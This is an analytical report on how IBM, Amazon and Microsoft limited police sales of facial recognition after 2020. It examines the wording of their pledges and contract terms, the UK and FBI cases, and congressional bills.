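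The point about video is weaker. Without video support, the platform itself cannot scan a street live, but police could still identify a filmed demonstrator the next day from a single frame. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an algorithm test explains that British police already run face searches on still images from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. The missing feature therefore protects people from being tracked in real time but does much less for their anonymity afterwards.

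Mufti described identifying suspects against a database, which is one-to-many matching. IBM had told the US government that this type of system was the most open to abuse. IBM could consistently have argued that the technology is dangerous in the hands of a repressive state and acceptable in Britain, but its 2023 defence, as Wilding reports it, did not make that argument.

Matt Mahmoudi, a technology researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honour its earlier statements by ending sales. If Mahmoudi is right about the law, the contract clearly falls under Krishna's list of condemned uses. British courts have not ruled every use unlawful. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of the technology breached privacy rights and equality law, but the force later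 resumed using it. Mahmoudi also reads more into the 2020 letter than it contains, since Krishna never promised to give up one-to-many matching.

Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of being willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract. IBM cannot answer that moral charge with any definition of "general purpose." Krishna had invoked Floyd's death in the letter, and IBM received public credit for its exit in that context. Three years later, it was relying on a qualifier that most readers had missed. IBM kept to the wording of its announcement, but the contract is hard to reconcile with what the company had allowed people to believe.

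By then Krishna's letter was gone from IBM's website, as TechSpot, a technology news site, found in 2023. Web archives suggested that IBM had removed it in early 2022. Bidding for the Home Office contract closed in May of that year. Nobody has shown that the removal was connected to the contract, although the timing invites suspicion. IBM continued to cite its 2020 commitment after the letter disappeared.

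### The British system in 2025 and 2026

Police facial matching, the last stage of the plan, has moved slowly. The Home Office's *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024) says the department intended to have a basic version of its new national service in spring 2024. The notice also describes a possible extension that would let officers photograph people in the street and search for their faces by phone. Thirty-five local forces already used a mobile fingerprint check that ran through the same gateway.

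Police still had not begun operational tests in March 2026. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told Parliament that they would begin "in the coming months" as part of a £26 million investment in a national system (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026).

The face-matching algorithm in the new service comes from Idemia, which won a separate competition. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested it and found settings at which its accuracy did not vary significantly between demographic groups. Neither the Home Office's summary of that test nor Jones's answer mentions IBM. If the Home Office has kept to the 2023 design, IBM runs the platform and Idemia's software compares the faces. The government's data protection assessments of the project might have confirmed this, but in December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, allowed the Home Office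 to withhold them (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025)).

Other parts of the Home Office's biometric systems also used IBM's software. A separate £6.0 million deal, made without advertising, covers support and maintenance of that software until April 2026 (Home Office notice, 2024). On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate for police facial recognition and create an independent oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). IBM had called for a US national debate about the technology in 2020.

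### IBM's answers to the five questions

IBM stopped marketing, selling and updating its general-purpose facial recognition products for all customers. This market exit was broader than a refusal to sell to the police, but IBM could still build facial recognition systems to order.

There is no good evidence of what the exit cost IBM. Neither Krishna nor Axios's report gave a sales figure or market share. The business appears to have been small. IBM told Axios that it had already informed its customers, but the news did not become public until the letter, which would be surprising if IBM had been a leading supplier. Even the British contract, at £6.8 million a year, is minor for a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. Without evidence that the product made a profit, IBM's exit does not show that a firm will give up a profitable AI product.

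The protests cannot fully explain the decision. IBM told Axios that it had made its decisions over a period of months, whereas Floyd had died only two weeks before the letter. His killing and the protests may explain why IBM announced the exit when it did, and in a letter about racial justice. Inaccuracy does not fully explain the decision either, since IBM had already cut its error rates after *Gender Shades*. The commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* suggests that IBM acted from both principle and self-interest, avoiding lawsuits and boycotts and gaining goodwill in Congress. Giving up a small product with a bad reputation would also have been easy.

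Rivals easily filled whatever gap IBM left. Idemia supplies the algorithm for Britain's new service, and London's Metropolitan Police and the South Wales force had NEC's software tested in 2023. IBM's withdrawal did not keep it out of the British supply chain, because a police system needs a platform as well as an algorithm.

Krishna attached no expiry date or condition to the exit, so a more accurate algorithm or a new federal law would not automatically end it. IBM said in 2023 that the exit still stood, and nothing in the Home Office contracts shows the company selling a general-purpose face product again. But IBM has never defined "general-purpose," so outsiders cannot tell which sales would break its commitment.

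## Amazon: a one-year pause that never ended

On 10 June 2020, two days after IBM's letter, Amazon announced a narrower halt than IBM's, barring police from using its facial recognition software for one year. The halt was still in Amazon's terms of service in May 2026, though in wording that covers less than most readers of the announcement would have assumed.

### What Amazon was selling, and for how much

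In late 2016, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, released Rekognition, a set of online tools for analysing images and video. The tools can label objects, recognise celebrities, estimate a person's gender and compare faces. A police force can upload its mugshots and search them on Amazon's computers, so it needs no servers of its own.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was one of the first police customers. *ACLU: Amazon shouldn't sell face-recognition tech to police* (Johnson, 2018) reports that the office paid $400 to load 305,000 booking photographs and then $6 a month. At those prices, it would have paid Amazon about $640 between early 2017 and June 2020.

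Johnson reports that deputies were using the tool about 20 times a day after a year, which would be about 7,000 searches annually. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, however, cites records of just over 1,000 searches in a year, by more than 150 officers. The officers mostly used the software to investigate minor crimes, but also tried it on dead bodies, people who refused to give their names and artists' sketches of suspects. Police credited it with dozens of arrests. *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (Shepherd, 2018) reports that the office adopted a policy on its use only in late April 2018, more than a year after it started using the software.

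Amazon's other known police customer, the city of Orlando, Florida, paid nothing. Its trial began in December 2017 and was more ambitious than Washington County's searches of stored photographs. The plan was for officers to upload a face and for Rekognition to alert them when that person walked past a city camera. Orlando Weekly reported that little of this worked. Amazon employees visited City Hall many times to install the system on eight cameras, but the network could carry only one video feed at a time, and that feed often dropped out. Some cameras caught only the tops of people's heads. "We've never gotten to the point to test images," said Rosa Akhtarkhavari, the city's chief information officer. Orlando ended the trial in July 2019.

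Amazon sent Orlando a contract extension that would have let the company store the city's data and use them to improve its machine learning. The city said it never agreed to those terms.

Amazon did not tell Johnson how many police agencies used Rekognition, and by mid-2019 Washington County and Orlando were still the only ones known. Agencies in California and Arizona had asked Washington County about the software. In 2018, Amazon employees met officials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, to market it (Guliani, 2018, *Amazon met with ICE officials to market its facial recognition product*). Amazon was giving away engineers' time to enter a market that it hoped would grow, but by 2020 police use of Rekognition was still hardly a business for the company.

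### The 2018 disclosure

The public learned of these customers on 22 May 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails and contracts that its state branches had obtained through public records requests. The ACLU of Northern California reported that Amazon had promised Orlando free consulting, and that Washington County had signed a non-disclosure agreement to see Amazon's product plans. The county later cited the agreement to justify withholding documents. A county employee had warned that the ACLU might see the arrangement as "the government getting in bed with big data".

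Amazon advertised Rekognition as able to track people, monitor crowds and find "people of interest". It had also recommended the software for police body camera footage, but removed the mention after the ACLU complained.

More than two dozen organisations wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking him to stop selling the software to governments. Clare Garvie, a surveillance researcher at Georgetown University, told Johnson that the technology differed little from what other companies already sold to police. But she worried that Amazon, with its huge customer base and a price of $6 a month, could bring face searches to forces that had never thought of buying them.

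Matt Wood, who ran AI at AWS, replied in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition* that there had been no reported police abuse of Rekognition, and that banning promising technologies because bad actors might one day misuse them was the wrong approach. Wood argued that the world would be very different if people had been unable to buy computers because computers can do harm.

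The campaigners had asked Amazon to refuse one kind of customer, not for anyone to ban the technology, so the comparison with computers doesn't address their request. The absence of reported abuse was also weak evidence that none had occurred, since police rarely disclose face searches and one of Amazon's two known police customers was bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

### A test that cost $12.33

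The ACLU then tested the software itself, as described in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). For $12.33, the group used Rekognition, with Amazon's default settings, to search 25,000 public arrest photographs for the face of every member of the House and Senate. The software matched 28 of the 535 members to photographs of other people.

Much of the result came from the size of the gallery. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to roughly one error per 480,000 comparisons. That low rate was still enough to falsely link one in 19 members of Congress to an arrest.

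Of the 28 false matches, 11 (nearly 40%) were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If every member had faced the same risk, a share that high would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But the test cannot separate bias in the software from the effect of the gallery's make-up. A collection of arrest photographs with many Black faces would produce more false matches for Black members of Congress even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

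Amazon objected to the threshold, which was Rekognition's default of 80%. Rekognition gives its similarity scores as percentages, which Amazon calls confidence levels. On 26 July 2018, the day the ACLU published, Amazon said that it guided police to use at least 95%. The next day, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) recommended 99% and said that 80% suited many general uses but not public safety. Amazon reran the test at the higher setting against a gallery 30 times larger and reported no false matches.

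Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, agreed with Amazon on this point, saying in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that nobody would claim the ACLU had set the threshold appropriately. But zero false matches at the higher threshold proves little without a count of the true matches missed.

The ACLU's best reply concerned what Amazon had told police before the test. In June 2017, Amazon and Washington County wrote a blog post to teach others how to search arrest photographs, and it set the threshold at 85%. ACLU of Northern California also pointed out, in *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, that Amazon had gone from 80% to 99% in 48 hours.

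Washington County's deputies used neither figure, because they searched without a threshold. Grother defends this practice when investigators have time to check each face, citing the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, where police searched the state's database for a suspect who would not give his name. Wood also said that police used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow the field for human reviewers. That may be reasonable, but it makes the 99% recommendation irrelevant to the one police customer known to be searching for suspects. Gizmodo concluded that Amazon's excuses did not match the actual use of its software.

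Amazon could have settled some of this by letting outsiders test the software. NIST confirmed to FedScoop that the company had not submitted its algorithms for testing (*Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 audit found high error rates for darker-skinned women in Rekognition's gender classifier, but Amazon disputed the findings.

### Employees and shareholders

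On 21 June 2018, Amazon employees sent Bezos a letter that Gizmodo printed in full. They asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, to stop hosting Palantir, a data analysis company that worked for ICE, and to disclose which police agencies used its services. "We refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights," they wrote. They recalled that IBM's systems had helped Hitler in the 1940s and that IBM had not taken responsibility at the time.

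The Sociable's *450 Amazon employees tell Bezos to kick Palantir off AWS* reports over 450 signatures, far fewer than the roughly 7,700 employees who backed a climate proposal at Amazon the next year. Google's staff had just persuaded their employer not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, but Amazon made no similar concession.

Three days before the employees wrote to Bezos, nineteen investor groups had written to warn him that Rekognition could hurt the share price as well as people's privacy. In May 2019 they brought two proposals to a shareholder vote, after Amazon had tried to keep them off the ballot. One would have barred sales of facial recognition to government agencies unless the board approved them, and it won 2.4% of the vote. The other asked for an independent study of the harm Rekognition might do to civil rights and privacy, and it won 27.5%,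 according to Dastin (2019), in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*.

Bezos controlled 16% of the shares and the board opposed both proposals, so neither had much chance of passing. Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal* puts support for the study at 37%, excluding Bezos's shares. Open MIC, the non-profit that organised the proposal, called the result a red flag for the board. The result also showed a clear limit on what investors wanted, since more than a quarter of all votes favoured finding out more about the product but almost none favoured restricting its sale.

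Shareholder support for scrutiny kept growing after the moratorium began. A 2022 proposal for Amazon to examine how customers use its products failed with 40.3% of the vote, according to *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot*, a list from ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors. In February 2026, Amazon planned to block a vote on a proposal about its AI sales to the Department of Homeland Security and Israel's military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).

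By early 2020, two years of pressure had led Amazon to give stricter advice on thresholds and make some edits to its marketing. Amazon was also rewriting its contract terms to set rules for police customers. In its 2022 statement to shareholders, it said it had spent significant resources on those terms and had consulted police customers and civil society groups. Such detailed rules imply that Amazon expected to keep its police customers, so the moratorium a few months later was a sudden change of course.

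### Two paragraphs in June 2020

Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two paragraphs long. The first announces the moratorium and names Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics as organisations that could go on using the software to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families. In the second, Amazon explains that it had long asked for stronger regulation, that "Congress appears ready to take on this challenge", and that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

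The announcement did not mention George Floyd, racial bias or wrongful arrests. Amazon did not concede any fault in the software or promise to change it. It also did not define "police" or say whether the halt covered federal agents or forces outside the United States.

The Democrats' police reform bill, then before Congress, would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned the software from their body cameras, according to Michigan Public (2020). Amazon's known police customers were local, so even if the bill had passed, it would not have supplied most of the rules Amazon said it was waiting for.

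In Fortune (2020), Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called the announcement "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year making the software more accurate and then lobby for weak rules that would let it profit. The announcement left Amazon free to do that, but the company did not resume sales to police when the year ended.

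The moratorium was due to expire on 10 June 2021, and Congress had passed no law on facial recognition by then. In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt "until further notice" (*Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). The company gave no reason, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition*. King County, which includes Amazon's home city of Seattle, was then considering its own ban. ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but asked lawmakers to end police use of the technology, no matter which company supplies it.

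In 2020 Amazon said how long the moratorium would last and what it was for. The May 2021 extension gave neither an end date nor a purpose, so Amazon could resume sales without a new law or continue the halt after Congress passed one.

### The terms in force

The moratorium is a clause in the AWS Service Terms, the contract that every customer accepts. In section 50.9.1 of the 11 May 2026 version, AWS states that it has a moratorium on the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". The next sentence exempts searches to identify or locate missing persons.

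That is narrower than the announcement, which covered "police use" of Amazon's facial recognition technology and did not mention criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms did not mention the moratorium on 24 June 2020 but did on 26 June, already limited to criminal investigations. Amazon's qualifier therefore appeared 16 days after the headlines, whereas IBM's, "general purpose", was in the letter that people praised.

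The exemption also changed. The announcement gave it to named charities and a company that look for victims, but the contract lets police themselves search for missing people. Amazon's computers cannot distinguish a search for a runaway from a search for a suspect, so the limit depends on police being honest about their purpose.

The clause also leaves out most of Rekognition's other features. Police can still use the software to find weapons in photographs or to analyse a single face for gender or emotion. Some of the best-known evidence against the product came from the 2019 audit of its gender classification, which the moratorium does not cover.

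Section 50.8 of the same contract contains the rules that Amazon wrote in early 2020. They apply when a "Law Enforcement Agency" uses face comparison in criminal investigations, and they require the agency to:

- have a trained person examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match in a way that affects someone's civil liberties;
- train its staff to run the system and interpret its results;
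- get independent approval, such as a warrant, before sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm;
- tell the public how it uses facial recognition.

The AWS contract appears to regulate in one clause what it forbids in the next. This is partly because Amazon wrote the rules before the moratorium and never removed them, and they would be ready if the company lifted the moratorium. The two clauses also use different terms for the customer. AWS defines a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, but it does not define a police department. If "police department" is the narrower term, some agencies may use face comparison to investigate crimes as long as they follow the rules in section 50.8.

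A literal reading of the contract gives these results:

| Customer and purpose | Position under the 2026 terms |
|---|---|
| City police comparing faces to find a robbery suspect | Barred |
| City police comparing faces to find a missing child | Allowed |
| City police searching seized photographs for guns | Allowed, since this is not face comparison |
| The FBI comparing faces to find a robbery suspect | Unclear; allowed under the section 50.8 rules if the FBI is not a "police department" |
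| Immigration officers comparing faces to find someone to deport | Apparently allowed, since deportation is a civil matter |

It is also unclear whether the moratorium covers sheriff's offices. Most people would call Washington County's deputies police, but they do not work for a police department. In a later proposal, posted by the responsible-investment network PRI, shareholders called it unclear whether the moratorium covers other government agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2021 that 19 of the 24 agencies it surveyed used facial recognition.

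Amazon could remove the doubt by adding a definition. It has not done so in more than six years, which leaves it free to sell face comparison to federal agencies without formally ending the moratorium.

### The FBI's Project Tyr

That question became practical in January 2024, when FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, found a new entry in the Justice Department's public list of its AI projects. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of using Rekognition under the name Project Tyr. According to the entry, the FBI would adapt the software to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos.

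The entry did not mention facial recognition. FedScoop asked whether the FBI could use it through the project, and the Justice Department did not answer. Amazon's reply did not settle the question either. Its spokesman said the company had imposed a moratorium on "police departments' use" of face comparison in criminal investigations, that it was false to suggest Amazon had relaxed it, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it.

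Computer Weekly then asked Amazon more specifically whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI, whether Amazon had blocked the bureau's access to the face functions, and whether local police could access them through the FBI. Amazon answered with the same statement.

The public evidence supports Amazon's claim that the project did not breach the moratorium. Rekognition handles objects and faces through separate functions, each with its own permission, so the FBI could search for weapons without comparing faces. But Amazon's denial would hold even if the FBI did compare faces, as long as the bureau does not count as a police department. The bureau had reportedly begun testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video in 2018.

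Amazon's promise never covered sorting photographs of guns, so Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, overstated the case when he argued that any supply of Rekognition to the Justice Department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had broken it. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future made a better point, that a company can decide for itself what its promise means. Amazon did not have to disclose what it had decided.

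### The allegations about British police

In a lawsuit in Britain, former employee Charles Forrest alleges that Amazon broke the moratorium by selling Rekognition to British law enforcement. He also alleges that executives indirectly sold facial recognition services to Russia in violation of US trade law. Amazon denies breaking the moratorium and says it does not let police use Rekognition's face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, which covered the dispute in June 2024.

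These are one party's claims in a legal dispute with a former employer, and Biometric Update reports no court finding on them. The allegation about Russia concerns trade law and, even if true, would not show a breach of the moratorium. The allegation about British police is directly relevant, because the clause has no geographical limit and a British force is a police department on any ordinary reading. Amazon therefore could not rely on the ambiguity that protects it in the case of the FBI.

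To prove a breach, Forrest would still have to show which features the police used and why. A force could buy Rekognition to read text in images or look for missing people without breaching the terms. Amazon runs the computers that make every comparison, so it has the records that would settle the question, but the contract does not require it to publish them. Section 50.8 requires agencies to disclose their use, but that would not help much either, because it depends on agencies to report themselves.

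### Amazon's answers to the five questions

Amazon's moratorium applied only to police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and the company did not stop developing the software. The AWS terms still allow it to improve the service with images that customers process in Rekognition, unless the customers opt out, but it may not reuse the face vectors.

The moratorium cost Amazon close to nothing in lost fees. At Washington County's price, a thousand police forces would together pay $72,000 a year in monthly fees, while Amazon's revenue in 2020 was $386 billion. Low fees can still be worthwhile if they lead police to buy storage and other cloud services, but Amazon could keep selling those during the moratorium. Amazon gave up more in the future market that its engineers had been pursuing in Orlando and its sales staff at ICE, though the contract may still leave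 the federal part of that market open.

The protests of 2020 best explain the decision. Lawyers, employees and investors had pressed Amazon for a halt since 2018 without success, but the company acted two weeks after Floyd's death and two days after IBM did. The earlier campaign still mattered because it had made Rekognition the country's best-known police face recognition product and had presented Amazon with a specific demand. A company with a less notorious product might not have acted.

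Police had little trouble finding other suppliers. Gresham, a city on the other side of Portland from Washington County, had bought similar software from Vigilant Solutions in April 2018, and most US departments already used less famous firms. But Garvie feared that a giant company would make face search so cheap that every small force signed up, and counting the customers who switched would not measure that. Amazon's halt may have slowed that spread, but nobody can measure how many sales it prevented.

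The halt's greatest strength as a precedent is that it lasted well beyond its promised year. Amazon kept the restriction for years after the protests had faded and Congress had failed to pass the rules the company was supposedly waiting for. But the restriction is easy to keep because Amazon gives up so little, and the company can end it by editing a paragraph of its own contract.

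## Microsoft: no police sales until Congress acts

Microsoft made its promise on 11 June 2020, the day after Amazon. Its president, Brad Smith, had argued for two years that one company's restraint would achieve little unless the law held its rivals to the same standard.

### Smith's case for regulation

Smith set out the argument in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), a July blog post. The month before, critics had noticed a Microsoft marketing post from January that mentioned the potential for ICE to use facial recognition. Smith answered that the ICE contract covered email, calendars and document management, and that Microsoft had not worked on separating migrant families at the border.

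He then asked Congress to regulate the technology, beginning with a bipartisan commission of experts. He wrote that it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government. He added that restraint by a few suppliers would fail in practice because governments could keep buying from the others.

Smith made this second point in Microsoft's December 2018 post *Facial recognition*, which warned of a "commercial race to the bottom". When a supplier turns down a dubious contract, it loses the money to a less careful rival and the public is no better protected, so every supplier has a reason to accept the next one. A law that binds all suppliers keeps the careful ones from losing business this way.

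The law Smith proposed would make vendors open their products to independent testing. It would also require notices in shops that use facial recognition and human review of high-stakes decisions. Police could use the technology to follow a particular person through public places only with a court order or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. Smith did not propose requiring a court order for ordinary searches of a mugshot gallery.

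Microsoft also adopted six principles of its own, including one against deploying facial recognition where it believed police surveillance would endanger democratic freedoms. According to Smith, NIST had just ranked the company's algorithms at or near the top of the 127 it tested, so police might well have wanted Microsoft's product.

In April 2019 Microsoft president Brad Smith told a Stanford conference that a California law enforcement agency had wanted the company's facial recognition software in officers' cars and body cameras, to run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over", according to VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. Microsoft refused, reasoning that the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would hold more innocent women and minorities for questioning.

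Microsoft also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House rated not free. It agreed to supply an American prison after concluding that the setting was contained and the software would improve safety there. A spokesman would not name the customers Microsoft turned down, so outsiders cannot check the refusals or learn how much revenue the company gave up. If Smith's account is accurate, Microsoft was turning away police business a year before the protests.

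### The pledge and its condition

Smith made the 2020 pledge in an online interview with the Washington Post, which Bekker (2020) transcribes at length in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*. He said Microsoft "will not sell face recognition technology to police departments in the United States" until the country had "a national law in place grounded in human rights that will govern this technology".

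He added that Microsoft did not sell the technology to US police departments at the time, as a result of its principles. The pledge therefore ended no current sales. It replaced case-by-case decisions with a public commitment to refuse all US police departments.

Microsoft set no end date for its halt, which would last until Congress passed a law "grounded in human rights", so it continued by default when Congress did not act. Amazon had set a date in the hope that Congress would act before it, and had to decide in 2021 whether to extend its pause. Microsoft's approach also has a weakness, because Microsoft would judge whether a law met its condition and Smith did not say what would make one "grounded in human rights".

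Smith also argued against relying on halts like his own. He said it would not serve the country or its Black citizens well if all the responsible companies ceded the market to those "not prepared to take a stand". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a computer vision conference the following week that without a strong national law "we'll see responsible companies leaving the market and others stepping in", as GeekWire reported. This worry about a race to the bottom is fair, but it is also convenient for a company that hoped to return to the market.

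Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the pledge a good step but said Microsoft must end the sales permanently. Bailey (2020), in *Microsoft and Amazon Adopt Temporary Bans on Police Use*, urged both companies to abandon the technology. Bailey also found little pending in Congress that could meet Microsoft's condition for resuming sales.

### The Drug Enforcement Administration

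The pledge covered "police departments in the United States", which leaves out foreign police and, on the ordinary meaning of the words, federal agencies. The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, published six days later along with the emails, describes how Microsoft courted the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal agency, between September 2017 and December 2018.

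DEA staff visited a Microsoft office in Virginia in November 2017 for demonstrations of translation, transcription and facial recognition. According to BuzzFeed News, a Microsoft employee followed up with a summary that included the words "develop a face database" and asked about the next step towards a prototype. The ACLU says the DEA piloted the technology, but BuzzFeed News could not tell from the emails whether anyone had built the prototype. The DEA had not bought the technology by November 2018, partly because of criticism of the FBI's face searches.

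Another Microsoft employee was still asking the DEA for a meeting in November 2018, four months after Smith's first call for regulation. The company's sales staff were pursuing a federal police agency while Smith, its president, was asking Congress for the rules that would govern such a sale. The timing is awkward for Smith, but it doesn't make his call insincere, since he had never said that police should go without the technology until a law passed.

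Microsoft gave BuzzFeed News no immediate comment. Smith replied the next day in a Politico interview, which FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition* covered. He said that Microsoft had no federal law enforcement customers for facial recognition and would not allow uses that put people's fundamental rights at risk. Asked to commit to a federal moratorium, he declined, saying that the federal government does much besides law enforcement. But the DEA does little else, and Microsoft could have excluded the DEA, the FBI and ICE by name without affecting any other agency.

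### Washington State's law as the model

In the same interview, Smith offered Washington State's facial recognition law as a possible model for Congress. Governor Jay Inslee had signed it in March 2020, and it was to take effect in 2021. The law is the best guide to what Microsoft meant by its condition. Smith acknowledged in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* that one of the law's sponsors, Senator Joe Nguyen, was also a Microsoft employee.

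Under the law, a state or local agency must:

- give public notice of the purpose before it starts using facial recognition, and hold community meetings;
- buy only from vendors that let outsiders test the product for accuracy and for differences between groups;
- explain how it will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%;
- get a warrant for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or persistent tracking, except in an emergency or, with a court order, to find a missing person or identify a dead one;
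- tell criminal defendants before trial that it used the technology.

The ACLU of Washington opposed the law because it closely regulates only those three forms of live or continuous tracking. Police can still search a gallery with a still photograph without a warrant, the kind of search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams. The law bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. But if its 1% figure refers to false matches between pairs of faces, a product that returned nearly 10,000 wrong candidates from a gallery of a million would not be subject to the requirement.

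The group also objected that agencies that broke the rules would face no penalty, and that officials could use facial recognition to refuse people housing or health care as long as a human reviewed the decision. Inslee vetoed a task force that the legislature had added to the bill, which would have had seats for community representatives. Biometric Update reported that Washington's sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for essentially the opposite reasons. Opposition from both sides shows that the law constrained police somewhat, but it doesn't show that the law struck the right balance.

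Microsoft had already lobbied in 2019 against a stricter alternative, a Washington bill drafted by the ACLU that would have halted government use until certain conditions were met, including a report from the state's attorney general showing equal accuracy across skin colours, genders and ages (Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*). That opposition is hard to reconcile with Smith's warning about a race to the bottom, because the bill would have bound every supplier in the state at once, which he said a single company could not do. Smith argued in the post on the 2020 law that disputes over whether to ban the technology ended in gridlock, and that rules for its use would let the public keep benefits such as finding missing children.

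Quartz found that legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota, lobbied by Microsoft, took up bills with nearly identical language on human review. Microsoft was the only organisation to support the California bill, according to *State Lawmakers Value Corporate Money Over Consumer Privacy*, an opinion column in *Governing*. ACLU (2020) says that its coalition defeated that bill in early June, days before Smith's pledge. ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle responded to the pledge by asking Microsoft to drop its other state bills.

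*Technology Ethics in Action*, a 2022 collection of critical essays, argues that by appealing to law, Microsoft could confine criticism to the worst uses of facial recognition and keep earning from the rest without damage to its reputation. The motive is plausible, but a company can have a selfish reason to support a good law. The better objection is that a national copy of Washington's law would have let Microsoft start selling to police without requiring them to get a warrant for their most common kind of search.

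### What Congress did with the condition

The federal bill that Microsoft had endorsed could not have met the company's condition for selling to police. The Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019 would have required companies to get people's consent before collecting and sharing their face data, but it exempted government agencies, including police.

Several later bills did address police or federal agents.

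| Bill | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act (2020) | Barred most federal use without a warrant until a commission proposed rules and Congress adopted them | Senate committee |
| George Floyd Justice in Policing Act (2020) | Kept facial recognition off federal officers' body cameras, among many police reforms | Passed the House in 2020 and 2021; stalled in the Senate |
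| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act (2020) | Barred federal use until Congress authorised it, and withheld some grants from states and cities without similar limits | Committee; sponsors tried again in 2021 and 2023 |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act (2021) | Stopped agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to get, and data from firms such as Clearview AI that scrape photographs | Passed the House in 2024; no Senate vote |
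| Facial Recognition Act (2022) | Required a warrant, limited searches to serious crimes and forbade using the technology to track protesters | House committee; sponsors tried again in 2023 |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act (2026) | Barred ICE and the border agency from using facial recognition | Introduced by Democrats, then the minority in both chambers |

The two bills that passed the House would not clearly have met Microsoft's condition, because one dealt with federal body cameras and the other with buying data, and neither would have set general rules for police face searches. The Facial Recognition Act came closest to what Smith had described. It was stricter than Washington's law because it would have required a warrant for ordinary searches. The Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act would have created the kind of expert commission he asked for in 2018.

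The bills' sponsors also disagreed about whether to stop the technology or license it. Most of the proposals covered only federal agencies, whereas Microsoft's pledge concerned local police. Supporters of a moratorium would have considered it a national law grounded in human rights, but it would have left Microsoft with no police sales to resume.

By October 2026 Congress had still not met Microsoft's condition. A briefing based on reports published on Congress's website, reproduced in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), states that no overarching federal statute governed state and local police use of facial recognition, and that at least 18 states had introduced or enacted their own legislation in the previous five years. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for specified uses, while Oregon and New Hampshire forbid combining facial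 recognition with police body cameras.

State laws matter here because Microsoft has changed how it describes its condition for selling to police. In 2021 the company's lawyer Pooja Tolani told Maryland senators that it would not sell to police "until there are laws regulating it" (Tolani, in *Oral Testimony of Pooja Tolani*). She left out the words "national" and "grounded in human rights". On its product pages, Microsoft mentions human rights again and asks for "strong regulation", but doesn't say that it must be national. Under Tolani's wording, Washington State's law would already have allowed Microsoft to resume sales to police there. Microsoft has not used that reading, and its written rules make no exception for states that have passed laws.

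### From a spoken pledge to contract terms

Microsoft sells facial recognition through Azure, its cloud computing service, so it can enforce the pledge by controlling who gets access. In June 2022 it introduced a Limited Access policy for Azure's facial recognition features, which required new customers to apply and state their purpose. Existing customers had a year to get their use approved and would lose access from 30 June 2023 if they did not. Software that finds a face in a picture without identifying anyone stayed open to all.

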